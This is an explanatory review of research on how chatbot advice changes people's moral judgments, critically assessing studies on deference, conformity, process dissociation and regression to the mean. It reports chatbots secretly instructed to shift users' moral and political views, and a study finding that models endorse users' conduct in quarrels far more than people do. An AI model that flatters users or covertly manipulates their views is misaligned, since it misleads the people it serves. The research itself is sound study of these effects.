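# How using AI systems changes people's moral judgments, and what that means for AI trained on human preferences

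## What are moral intuitions, and how would anyone know that AI had changed them?

Moral psychology is the study of how people decide whether an act is right or wrong, who is at fault for it, and whose interests count. Moral psychologists now also study how people use artificial intelligence (AI). People ask chatbots, programs that converse in ordinary language, whether they have treated a friend badly. They also delegate to AI systems, which means having them carry out tasks or make decisions on their behalf, and some of those tasks leave room for lying or cheating. Some people keep a chatbot as a companion. Any of these habits might change the user's moral views. Sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user more than is warranted, could make people surer that they were right in a quarrel, and months with an attentive companion could persuade someone that software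 has feelings that can be hurt. It is hard to find out whether this happens, mostly because people's moral views shift from week to week even when they don't use AI.

### Intuitions and judgments

A moral intuition is a quick, unreasoned sense that something is right or wrong. A moral judgment is a stated verdict on an act or a person, such as "she shouldn't have read his letters". *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) gives an influential account of how the two are related. In this account, a verdict usually appears in the mind all at once, with a feeling of approval or disapproval and no awareness of having weighed anything. Reasoning comes later, when somebody asks for a justification, and it works more like a lawyer arguing a case than a judge deciding one.

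Haidt's example is a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who sleep together once on holiday, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and come to no harm. Most people say at once that this was wrong. They then look for reasons, find that those reasons don't apply to the story, and often end by saying that they can't explain why it was wrong but just know it was. In the original interviews, 20% of participants said at first that the siblings' behaviour was OK, and only 32% said so after the interviewer had countered their arguments.

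In Haidt's theory, other people play a large part in moral judgment. An argument can change a listener's mind by triggering a new intuition, and sometimes learning that a friend disapproves is enough. A chatbot might in principle influence people in either way. Haidt also allows that a person may reason their way to a new judgment and state it while still having the old intuition. So an experiment could show that a chatbot had changed what people say about a case without showing whether it had changed their intuitions about it.

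Critics dispute both the example and the theory. When researchers asked, many participants said they did not believe the siblings' night had been harmless, so they did have a reason for their verdict. Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023), in *Thinking About Reasons for One’s Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, tested whether people only come up with reasons after they have judged. They told some participants to trust their gut reactions to a set of dilemmas and others to think of reasons that would justify their answers. Across three experiments, the people who thought about reasons gave more weight to moral norms, such as the ban on killing, regardless of how long they took to answer. In the first experiment, the two groups looked alike on the traditional score, which reflects how often a participant accepts harming someone for the greater good. The difference appeared only when the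 researchers estimated sensitivity to norms separately from sensitivity to consequences, so a study that uses only the traditional score could miss a change in moral judgment.

To measure an intuition directly, researchers have to keep people from reasoning, either by setting a deadline of a few seconds or by occupying their attention with something else. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* describes an experiment in which digits streamed across the screen below the dilemma, and participants had to press a key at every 5 while deciding. *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) pooled 68 studies, with 14,003 participants, that either hindered reflection in ways like these or encouraged it. The average effect on judgments about life-and-death dilemmas was not statistically significant. Either hurried and considered answers to these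 dilemmas are much alike, or the methods are poor at separating them.

A more careful procedure takes two answers from the same person. *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition on complex reasoning* describes a version in which participants rated a short story within about six seconds while remembering a pattern of crosses, then saw the story again and took as long as they liked to rate it. Bago, Bonnefon and De Neys used a two-answer procedure for choices in economic games in *Intuition Rather Than Deliberation Determines Selfish and Prosocial Choices*. A researcher could run the procedure before and after a month of chatbot use to see whether people's quick answers had changed or only their considered ones.

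Most studies of AI don't do this. Participants read about a case, take as long as they like and click on a scale, so their answers are considered and perhaps artificial. Haidt warned that interviews in which a stranger challenges every reply may produce more reasoning than people normally do when they make moral judgments. Showing that AI changes people's moral judgments therefore doesn't by itself show that it changes their moral intuitions.

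### Blame, consent and moral standing

Blaming someone means holding them at fault for a wrong, which is distinct from saying that they caused it, must pay for it or should be punished for it. If a dinner guest knocks over a vase, she caused the breakage and her insurer may pay for it, but whether she is to blame depends on whether she was careless or somebody jogged her elbow. Kupfer (2026), in *Mental states*, notes that the weight people give to intentions and outcomes depends on whether they are judging wrongness, blame or punishment. These distinctions matter for measurement because someone can become more punitive without thinking the act any worse.

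Consent is permission that makes acceptable an act that would otherwise wrong the person giving it. If a woman lends her neighbour her car for a trip to the shops and he drives it to another city, she agreed to the first trip but not the second. People differ on how much the person giving permission must know, how free of pressure they must be, and how far permission for one thing extends to another.

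A moral patient is a being that can be wronged and whose interests count for their own sake. People treat this status, called moral patiency, as a matter of degree. Gray and Wegner (2009), in *Moral typecasting*, compare an adult with a child, whom people see as less responsible for harm and more vulnerable to it. For example, mocking a five-year-old seems worse than mocking a grown man, but a broken promise seems worse coming from the man. Psychologists use the term "moral circle" for the boundary around the beings that a person counts as moral patients.

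Where people draw that boundary has a lot to do with mind perception, which is how much experience (feeling) and agency (planning and acting) they attribute to a being. Science News' *Two dimensions of mind perception* describes the survey of 2,399 people that identified these two dimensions. Participants compared pairs of characters on one of 18 mental capacities. Hunger, fear, pain and joy grouped together as experience, and self-control, memory and planning grouped together as agency. Moral concern tracked experience more closely than agency. How painful participants thought it would be to harm a character correlated at 0.85 with the character's experience and at 0.26 with its agency. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that neither predicts the other.) Someone who thinks a chatbot plans well but feels nothing will probably have little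 moral concern for it. Anthropomorphism is the broader habit of attributing human traits, such as feelings or intentions, to nonhuman things.

### What researchers measure

The most common measure is a rating of wrongness, often on a scale from 1 to 7. For blame, researchers may ask participants to divide 100 points among the parties, such as a driver, a car company and the car's software, or to rate each party separately. The choice affects what researchers can find, because with a fixed total, participants who blame the software more must blame another party less, while separate ratings let them blame the software without blaming the driver any less.

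Giving a moral rating costs participants nothing, but in paid games their choices affect their earnings. In a typical cheating game, the participant rolls a die in private and earns more for reporting a higher number. Researchers can't identify individual liars, but they can tell that cheating occurred if a group reports far too many sixes. In a punishment game, the participant sees one player treat another unfairly and may give up some of their own pay to reduce the offender's. Both games measure behavior, which can differ from ratings, since a person who rates cheating as very wrong may still cheat. When the person affected is human, both games can also reveal spillover, an effect of dealing with AI on how a person later judges or treats other people.

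Researchers use moral concern scales to measure judgments about moral patiency. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, asked participants how far they agreed with statements such as "Robots/AIs deserve to be treated with respect". Pauketat and Anthis (2022), in *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, gave 300 Americans eight measures, including support for AI rights and donations to charities. The measures fell into three clusters, with mind perception separate from practical consideration. A person may believe that an AI has a mind, judge that mistreating it is wrong or be willing to pay for its welfare without doing the other two.

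To compare changes across such different scales, researchers use an effect size called d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals within a group vary around their average. In one experiment by Pauketat and colleagues, 254 people read about a fictional assistant called Corion. Some read that Corion could switch itself on and change its own goals, and others read that it could not. When asked to rate Corion's autonomy from 0 to 100, the groups averaged about 75 and 12, with a standard deviation of roughly 20 in each, so d was 3.2. This effect is very large, as expected, because the text had just told participants how autonomous Corion was. The effects on the two scales of moral concern for AI were much smaller, with d at 0.44 and 0.33.

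By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow the usual bell curve and one person is drawn at random from each group, a d of 0.44 means that the person who read about the autonomous Corion shows more concern about 62 times in 100. With no effect the figure would be 50, and at a d of 3.2 it is 99. A whole group can drift from "very wrong" to "wrong", so a large d does not mean that anyone changed sides. Because d is calculated by dividing by the standard deviation, the same half-point shift gives a larger d in a group of like-minded people than in a mixed one.

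### What each design can show

The Corion experiment randomly assigned participants to read different descriptions. The groups should therefore have been alike beforehand, so the description is the most likely cause of the difference between them. But the experiment took a single session, so it can't show whether the difference lasts even until the next day, and reading a page about an imaginary assistant is very different from using a real one regularly.

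Asking the same people the same questions in repeated waves, days or weeks apart, can show whether a change lasts. It also shows that people's answers change considerably even when nobody has tried to change them. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, and gave them the same six again after 6 to 8 days. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.66. On the average dilemma, 49% of participants changed their rating, by nearly two points on a seven-point scale, and 14% crossed the midpoint, from "should do it" to "should not" or the reverse. People who reported changing their minds after reflection or discussion accounted for only about a sixth of the changed ratings, and people who had changed a rating once were more likely to do so again in a third wave. If a study found that 14% of chatbot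 users reversed a verdict like these within a week, that alone would not be evidence that the chatbot had changed their judgments.

Such a researcher lacks a comparison group. For sustained exposure (repeated interaction over days or longer), the best way to get one is a randomised trial lasting about a month. Researchers randomly assign participants to use a chatbot daily or do without it, and question everyone before and after. Ordinary instability in people's answers should be the same in both groups, so a difference between them suggests that the chatbot had an effect. However, people drop out, often for reasons connected with the treatment, and members of the comparison group go on using AI. A month is also short compared with the years over which habitual use might change someone's judgments. Comparing existing users with non-users can cover those years, but it cannot show whether the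 use or the moral outlook came first.

### What else could explain a change

That last weakness is self-selection. People who take up an AI companion may already have differed from other people. Pauketat and Anthis found that science-fiction fans, and people inclined to believe that technology can have a spirit, showed more moral concern for AI than others did. If these people are also more likely to use AI companions, users will show more concern than non-users even if the companions have no effect. Self-selection can also affect recruitment, which is why Pauketat and colleagues advertised the Corion experiment simply as a "Social Science Study".

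Demand effects are changes in answers that arise because participants guess what the researchers want. Someone who reads that an AI feels pleasure in a cool breeze and is then asked whether AIs deserve respect can easily guess what the study is testing. Paid games reduce the problem because pleasing the researcher costs participants money. Memory is a problem when a study repeats its questions in several waves. Participants who recall their earlier answers may repeat them to look consistent, which hides a real change, or may alter them because they assume the researchers expect something new. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong changed the characters' names between waves for this reason.

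Regression to the mean is the least obvious of these threats. Suppose that 90 people rate how wrong an act is from 1 to 7. Thirty of them have a settled view of 3, thirty of 4 and thirty of 5. On any given day, a third of each group answers one point too high, a third one point too low and a third exactly right, depending on mood and attention. A researcher interested in extreme opinions picks out the ten people who answered 6 and the ten who answered 2. Those who answered 6 all have a settled view of 5, so a week later their answers spread over 4, 5 and 6, with an average of 5. Those who answered 2 all have a settled view of 3, and their average rises to 3 in the same way. Nobody's settled view has changed, and the average of all 90 is still 4. But if the researcher had asked the twenty people to chat with an AI in between, it would look as though the AI had moderated their opinions.

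Real data show this pattern. With a correlation of 0.66 between waves and a similar spread of ratings in each, people selected for ratings two points above the average in the first wave should be only about 1.3 points above it in the second. A comparison group selected by the same rule corrects for this, because its ratings will move towards the average by the same amount.

### Preference learning

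Preference learning means training an AI system on people's choices, ratings or comparisons so that it acts as they would want. The usual method is to show people two options at a time and ask which is better. For a chatbot, the options are two replies to the same message. For a system that allocates transplants, they might be two patients who need the one available kidney, each described by details such as age and years on the waiting list. A program works out a general pattern from thousands of these answers, such as how much an extra decade of life counts against three more years of waiting. The system then applies the pattern to cases that nobody was asked about. The learning target is what the training is meant to capture, namely the human preferences or judgments behind the answers.

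The method assumes that people's moral preferences are stable. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) point out that developers almost always question people only once. They gave participants the same choices about who should receive a kidney in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In a second study, with 82 participants, people gave their usual answer about 99% of the time in easy cases. In controversial cases, across both studies, they departed from it about 10 to 18% of the time, and statistical models fitted to different sessions made significantly different predictions. These changes occurred without any AI trying to influence the participants. When such changes go in no particular direction, a developer can average much of them out by asking more often. Asking more often doesn't help when the AI system itself causes preference drift, a change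 over time in the preferences it is meant to learn. If a chatbot nudges its users towards one kind of verdict, their later answers will reflect the nudge, and a system trained on those answers will appear to match its users' values very well.

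## Do conversations with a chatbot change moral judgments, and does the change last?

In *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) tested whether a chatbot can influence people's moral judgments. They collected their data on 21 December 2022, three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They had asked ChatGPT several times, in slightly different words, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Its answers sometimes favored the sacrifice and sometimes opposed it. They then showed these answers to Americans who had to judge the trolley problem. In the "switch" version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In the "bridge" version, someone can stop the trolley only by pushing a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people think it is acceptable to divert the trolley but not to push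 the stranger.

The advice changed judgments in both versions, and in the bridge version it reversed the majority judgment. Of the participants who read ChatGPT's case for the sacrifice, 63% said pushing the stranger was right, compared with 25% of those who read its case against. When the researchers attributed the same words to an unnamed "moral advisor", the figures were 72% and 17%. Participants underestimated how much the advice had affected them. 80% said they would have made the same judgment without it, but the judgments participants thought they would have made also tended to match the advice they had happened to read.

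The experiment took about five minutes, and participants judged the dilemma only once, after reading the advice. The analysis covers only the 767 people, out of 1,851 recruited, who could correctly say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. This leaves out the people who paid least attention, who were probably influenced least, so the effect on everyone who saw the advice may have been smaller.

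### Reasons or deference

In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) tested whether ChatGPT's advice influences people because of its arguments. In May 2023 they gave 1,269 people the bridge version of the trolley problem along with ChatGPT's old advice, because by then the chatbot recognised the problem and no longer took sides. Some participants saw the recommendation with its argument and others saw the recommendation alone. With the argument, 70% approved of pushing the stranger when the advice favoured it and 27% when the advice opposed it. Without the argument, 77% and 23% approved. The argument made no statistically significant difference, whether the advice was attributed to ChatGPT or to a moral advisor.

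Participants found advice with an argument more plausible, but they were no more likely to follow it. Those who followed the advice also rated the same text as more plausible when it came from ChatGPT than when it came from the moral advisor, although they gave ChatGPT less moral authority. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people take any advice that gets them out of a painful choice and then look for a justification, much as Haidt's theory would predict. On this account, people who can't cite the advisor's authority say instead that the advice was sensible. The ChatGPT comparison covers only people who followed the advice, so the groups may have differed in other ways despite random assignment. *Justification optional*, the published version of the paper, says only that advice "might" offer an easy way out.

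*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) distinguishes deferring to an adviser from being convinced by the adviser's reasons. People defer when they believe something because the adviser said it, as when a student takes a physicist's word that there are more than four phases of matter. People are convinced by reasons when they consider them and see the point for themselves. If a friend tells someone buying a bike that a downhill mountain bike will be slow and uncomfortable on a flat ride to work, the buyer can see that this is right without trusting the friend's judgment about bikes. People can also do both at once. Philosophers who think deference is fine in physics often object to it in morality. Someone whose only reason for believing that eating meat is wrong is that a priest said so hasn't understood why it might be wrong, and will have to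 ask the priest about the next moral question too.

In the first of their three studies, Landes and colleagues gave 189 people in the UK six everyday dilemmas. In one, somebody has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would fetch $300 online. Each participant read four sentences of advice, written by GPT-4o, favouring either the selfish or the altruistic option. On a 100-point scale, those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read altruistic advice. Attributing the advice to ChatGPT or to "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy" made no detectable difference, although participants rated Shields as more reliable. The University of Kent's *People’s trust in AI systems to make moral decisions* also reports experiments in which people trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, even when the advice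 was identical. How much people say they trust an AI adviser is therefore a poor guide to whether its advice will affect them.

The second study tested whether advice would still sway people when it came from a system that had given them bad answers. The 490 participants judged one of two dilemmas and then tried out a system called AdviceAI, which the researchers had instructed to give useless answers to half of them and which gave sensible answers to the rest. When one participant asked the useless version about teammates who weren't doing their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. Participants rated the sensible system's advice at 38 and the useless system's at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50. Everyone then saw the same prewritten advice about the dilemma they had judged at the start. Selfish advice moved their answers by about 18 points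 in the selfish direction, whichever system they had used.

In their third study, Landes and colleagues tested whether people respond to an adviser's reasons, if not to the adviser's record. They gave 663 people selfish advice with good reasons, no reasons or absurd reasons, such as that laptops may become sentient and feel underappreciated if they sell for only $200. Advice without reasons, padded with a neutral retelling of the dilemma, moved answers about 7 points in the selfish direction. Adding good reasons did not work significantly better. Absurd reasons moved answers about 7 points in the other direction, which the researchers had not predicted. They conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and defer to it if nothing looks wrong.

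That conclusion may be too strong. The neutral retelling reminded participants that the laptop would sell for $300 online, so even those given the "no reasons" advice could see the main reason, which was getting $300 instead of $200. A fairer test would use a dilemma in which the arguments are hard to think of, so that a good adviser could offer reasons participants hadn't considered. The dilemmas were also hypothetical, which gave the advice little chance to flatter participants, as advice about a real quarrel might. All three studies measured judgments within minutes of the advice, and Landes and colleagues think the effects may not have lasted long.

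A study of conformity found that an AI's reasons did matter. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) adapted Solomon Asch's classic experiments, in which people hear others give the same wrong answer before giving their own. In a single session, 165 Russian participants judged 18 trolley-type dilemmas. On 12 of these, three of the four groups first heard an answer that went against what most people think is right. One group heard it from six actors on a video call. Another heard it from a supposed AI, which was really a researcher playing recordings of a robotic voice. A third heard the AI add a sentence or two of ethical justification. The control group judged the dilemmas alone. People conformed to the AI that gave reasons about as much as to the human majority, and significantly less to the AI that gave none (d = 0.80).

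Participants also wrote each answer down privately after saying it aloud. In the group with the human majority, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, so people were often going along with the others without agreeing. The figure was 2.6% for the AI that gave reasons and 0.8% for the AI that did not. Venerina and colleagues suggest that AI reasoning may therefore change attitudes in a way that outlasts the conversation. But participants wrote their answers moments after speaking, and those in the AI groups had little reason to write something different because no other people were on the call. The direction of the change is also unclear, because Venerina and colleagues describe the scripted answers as favouring moral rules but conclude that the AI pushed people towards maximising good outcomes.

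The results of Landes and colleagues suggest why reasons might have mattered more in the conformity study. An unpopular verdict with no explanation may look like a malfunction, and some participants who heard the AI without reasons said in interviews that it was under-trained. A sentence about ethical principles could remove that suspicion. But this doesn't explain everything. Pushing a stranger off a bridge is also unpopular, yet a recommendation from ChatGPT without reasons was enough to make most readers approve of it. One difference is that Krügel and colleagues' participants read a single verdict, whereas Venerina and colleagues' participants heard twelve strange ones.

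### Separating rules from outcomes

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots on GPT-4o and brought their users back later to test whether such changes last. One chatbot reasoned from deontological principles, which hold that people have a duty to follow moral rules, such as the rule against killing, whatever the consequences. The other reasoned from utilitarian principles, which hold that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. The researchers used a method called process dissociation to measure how far each chatbot changed its users' attachment to rules and to outcomes.

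Process dissociation deals with an ambiguity in the trolley problem. A person who won't push the stranger off the bridge may feel strongly about the rule against killing or may simply not care much about the five people on the track. The refusal looks the same in either case. The method therefore uses two kinds of dilemma. In an incongruent dilemma, causing harm breaks a rule but leads to the better outcome, as when pushing the stranger saves five lives. In a congruent dilemma, the harm is similar but the benefit is too small to justify it, as it would be if pushing the stranger saved five parked bicycles. Rules and outcomes then both count against the harm. From the proportion of each kind in which a person rejects the harm, researchers calculate a score for sensitivity to outcomes, U, and a score for adherence to rules, D:

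U = P(reject harm, congruent) − P(reject harm, incongruent)

D = P(reject harm, incongruent) / (1 − U)

The formulas follow from a simple model of how people answer. A person decides by outcomes with probability U, rejecting the harm in congruent dilemmas and accepting it in incongruent ones. Otherwise, the person rejects the harm with probability D because it breaks a rule. The chance of rejecting the harm is therefore U + (1 − U) × D in a congruent dilemma and (1 − U) × D in an incongruent one. Subtracting the second from the first gives U, and dividing the second by 1 − U gives D.

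Suppose someone rejects the harm in 80% of congruent dilemmas and 50% of incongruent ones. Then U = 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30, and D = 0.50 / 0.70 = 0.71. Another person also rejects the harm in 50% of incongruent dilemmas but in only 60% of congruent ones, which gives U = 0.10 and D = 0.56. The two would get the same score in a study that used only trolley-type dilemmas, although the first person is both more sensitive to outcomes and more attached to rules.

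The scores are rough when there are few dilemmas. Lyu and colleagues used ten of each kind. If the first person in the example had rejected the harm in seven congruent dilemmas instead of eight, U would have fallen to 0.20 and D to 0.63. D also can't be calculated for a perfect utilitarian, who rejects the harm in every congruent dilemma and in no incongruent one, because U is then 1 and the formula for D requires dividing by zero. The researchers excluded one such person from their first study and four from their second.

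### A follow-up after two weeks

In the first study, participants judged all 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, the researchers randomly assigned each of them to one of the two chatbots, and participants discussed every dilemma with it before judging that dilemma again. Two weeks after that, they judged the same 20 dilemmas alone for a third time. Of the 160 people who started, 124 remained in the analysis. The conversations averaged two or three exchanges per dilemma.

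The table gives the average scores from Lyu and colleagues in standard deviations, where 0 is roughly the average across both groups and all three waves.

| Score | Chatbot | Before | During the chatbot session | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adherence to rules (D) | Deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Adherence to rules (D) | Utilitarian | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Sensitivity to outcomes (U) | Deontological | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
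| Sensitivity to outcomes (U) | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

The groups were alike at the start. Each chatbot then raised the score that matched its principles and left the other score about where it was. During the chatbot session, the groups differed by d = 0.90 on adherence to rules and d = 0.98 on sensitivity to outcomes. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. The abstract calls this "only slight decay", which is fair for sensitivity to outcomes, where the difference shrank by about a quarter, but less so for adherence to rules, where it shrank by about two-fifths.

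No group judged the dilemmas without a chatbot, but practice and ordinary variation in people's judgments would have affected both groups alike. The chatbots are therefore by far the most likely reason that the two groups' judgments diverged.

Lyu and colleagues argue that because the change was still present after two weeks, participants had internalised the arguments and were not merely complying. The lasting difference does count against one kind of compliance, since no chatbot was present at the final session. But the researchers tested participants on the same 20 dilemmas they had discussed. Someone who remembered deciding in conversation that it was wrong to push the stranger could give the same answer two weeks later without being more attached to rules in general. Process dissociation can't detect this, because 20 remembered verdicts produce the same scores as a new principle. The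 researchers chose a two-week gap partly to reduce the role of memory, but a verdict that somebody has talked through is probably easier to remember than a rating on a scale. If participants had discussed ten of the dilemmas and later judged the other ten, a lasting difference would have been much better evidence of internalisation.

The second study does include new questions, though participants answered them in the same session. It had 274 American participants and a control group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Compared with that group, users of the deontological chatbot scored higher on adherence to rules (d = 0.77) and lower on sensitivity to outcomes (d = −0.75). Users of the utilitarian chatbot scored higher on sensitivity to outcomes (d = 0.67) but did not differ significantly on adherence to rules. All participants then rated 11 proposed policies that had not come up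 in the conversations, including free choice on abortion, compulsory vaccination, legal euthanasia, a ban on most private gun ownership and the torture of terrorists.

Lyu and colleagues tested for an effect on these ratings using mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the difference between two groups is explained by a third variable, here the moral scores. The deontological chatbot raised adherence to rules, which in turn lowered agreement with ten of the policies and willingness to vote for all 11. The largest estimated effect, for abortion, was about half a point on a seven-point scale. The researchers found no such effect for the utilitarian chatbot. They had predicted this pattern because they think people who care more about rules are warier of actively changing anything, whereas people who care about outcomes can still disagree about what a policy's outcomes would be.

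These estimates are weaker evidence than the differences in moral scores because the researchers assigned the chatbots at random but could not assign people's attachment to rules. A religious upbringing might make someone both more attached to rules and more opposed to abortion. The estimates could then include an effect on views about abortion that the chatbot did not have. Comparing the groups' average policy ratings directly avoids this problem, but Lyu and colleagues' main results are the indirect effects.

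### When the first rating sets the direction

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) also followed people for two weeks and claim an even more durable effect. They asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate eight minor wrongs from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes a relative who performs badly, and in another, a man loudly tells his wife that the dinner she cooked tastes awful. After each rating, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the event again. For four events, the chatbot discussed the event and tried to change the participant's rating without telling them it was doing so. For the other four, it chatted about neutral subjects, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight events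 again.

The chatbot argued for leniency if the participant's first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. When it argued for strictness, average ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 straight after the conversation and were 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, they fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. Ratings of events that participants had not discussed stayed at about 5.5 throughout. The reported effect sizes are large, from 0.7 to more than 2, partly because participants' starting averages within each group were so close together. The immediate shift towards leniency averaged only half a point on a nine-point scale.

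When the direction is chosen this way, regression to the mean would look exactly like successful persuasion in both directions. It would not show up in the average for the undiscussed events, because falls in high ratings and rises in low ratings would offset each other.

Regression to the mean could account for roughly two-thirds of the lasting change. At the correlation that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found, an unusually high or low rating moves about a third of the way back to the average when people rate again. The average first rating in the Hong Kong experiment was 6.1, so without any persuasion, ratings that started at 7.5 should fall by about 0.5 points and ratings that started at 3.2 should rise by about 1. The actual changes after two weeks were 0.7 and 1.5. This estimate is only a guide, because the two studies used different materials and scales.

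Teng and colleagues also report an overall persuasion index, which divides each change in rating by the first rating and counts it as positive when it goes the way the chatbot was pushing. The index averaged 0.087 for the discussed events and −0.020 for the others straight after the conversations, and 0.158 and 0.030 two weeks later. These effects are much smaller (d = 0.18 and 0.41). The index still has the same problem, because it counts every drift towards the middle as persuasion for the discussed events, while for the undiscussed events it counts only rises as positive, so rises and falls partly cancel out.

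The researchers checked for regression to the mean by splitting the undiscussed events into those first rated above 5 and those first rated below 5. Neither set changed significantly over the five minutes of small talk, while the ratings of the discussed events did. This is good but not conclusive evidence that the conversations had some immediate effect. People who have spent five minutes talking about cats can repeat a rating they remember, whereas people who have discussed the event have to think about it afresh. A chatbot that discussed the same events without taking a side would have been a better comparison.

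The check provides weaker evidence about the following two weeks. By the follow-up, ratings of undiscussed events that started high had fallen significantly, as regression to the mean would predict, and ratings of those that started low had risen slightly. Teng and colleagues note that ratings of the discussed events held steady over the same period, and conclude that persuasion had lasted. But if ratings of the undiscussed events moved towards the middle during those two weeks, the gap between the two groups narrowed. To show a lasting effect, the researchers would need to compare how much ratings changed from first to last for discussed and undiscussed events that started equally high or equally low, and their check doesn't include that comparison. The abstract says the effect grew over the two weeks, but the ratings straight after the conversation and at the follow-up did not differ significantly.

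Participants also rated how severely each wrongdoer should be punished. These ratings moved slightly in the chatbot's direction at first, but overall the effect had disappeared two weeks later. This may be because the chatbot's instructions mentioned only immorality, though judgments of wrongness and punishment can also differ for other reasons.

Teng and colleagues say that participants were unaware of the attempt to persuade them. Their evidence is that participants liked the two chatbots equally and found them equally convincing, but this might well have happened even if participants had noticed that one chatbot was arguing with them.

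### Influence in passing

In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues and Teng and colleagues, the chatbot discussed a moral question and was instructed to favor one side. Most people use chatbots for other purposes, so any influence on their moral or political views would be a side effect. Two large projects have tested this kind of influence, but both measured attitudes to public policy rather than judgments about whether an act is wrong.

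For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot service and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned some participants to a version with secret instructions. For eight weeks, this version argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

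Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion on basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. When the researchers treated one of their questions as a yes-or-no vote, covert argument shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, which was not distinguishable from zero, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points. One reason for the gap is that after five weeks, only a third of the covert group had had a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the service, which raised the figure to 60% by the end.

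Lack of exposure is at most part of the explanation. Even if the entire effect came from the 60% who encountered the subject, it would be only about 0.06 standard deviations among them, a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert version mentioned basic income at most once per session and only in passing, and when it argued against the policy, it often acknowledged the benefits first. The comparison also favours the open conversation because Velez and colleagues measured its effect immediately afterwards.

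In a smaller experiment during the first four weeks, participants were paid to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some a favourable view and others a balanced one. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. A one-sided chatbot can therefore change people's attitudes for weeks if they discuss the subject with it.

Writing assistants can influence people's views without any conversation. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about a public issue while an AI system suggested sentence completions that favoured one side. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for people with felony convictions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views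 on social issues*. In a survey after the task, participants' attitudes had moved towards the favoured side, and most had not noticed the bias. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning participants about the bias before or after they wrote did not prevent the shift, and that the suggestions changed attitudes more than ready-made arguments did. The researchers' explanation is that people who accept a suggestion are in effect writing the biased view themselves, and that writing something can change what the writer thinks.

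The difficulty that Velez and colleagues ran into did not arise in the writing experiments, because every participant had to write about the issue. The rarity of natural openings also doesn't protect people who ask a chatbot for moral advice, because they choose the subject themselves. Someone who asks whether to break a promise to an uncle will get an answer about that promise. How much this matters depends on how often people ask for such advice. Landes and colleagues suspect that they rarely do, since their participants largely rejected the idea that an AI's recommendation was a reason to change their minds.

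## What happens when the AI takes the user's side in a quarrel?

Some people ask chatbots about their own quarrels, though they may seldom ask whether breaking promises is wrong in general. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a sample of about 639,000 conversations with the company's chatbot, each from a different user. In about 6% of them, people asked what they should do in their own lives, and 12% of those requests concerned relationships. Relationship requests therefore made up less than 1% of the sample, but a chatbot can easily flatter the user in such conversations. It has only the user's account, the other party isn't there to object, and the user has a stake in the verdict, unlike someone judging the trolley problem.

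In the main study of these conversations, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI models approve of what their users have done. They then ran three single-session experiments with 2,405 Americans to find out how approval affects people's judgments of their own conduct.

### How often models approve

The researchers gave 11,587 prompts to 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek. For most prompts, another AI model then sorted the replies into those that approved of the user's action, those that disapproved and those that took no clear stance. The main measure leaves out the unclear replies:

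endorsement rate = approving replies / (approving replies + disapproving replies)

The best-known result, that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, comes from 3,027 requests for everyday advice. The human answers came from highly rated Reddit comments and advice columnists. Among replies that took a stance, people approved in 39% and models in about 87%. The 49% is therefore a gap in percentage points (48 elsewhere in the paper), and models approved more than twice as often as people.

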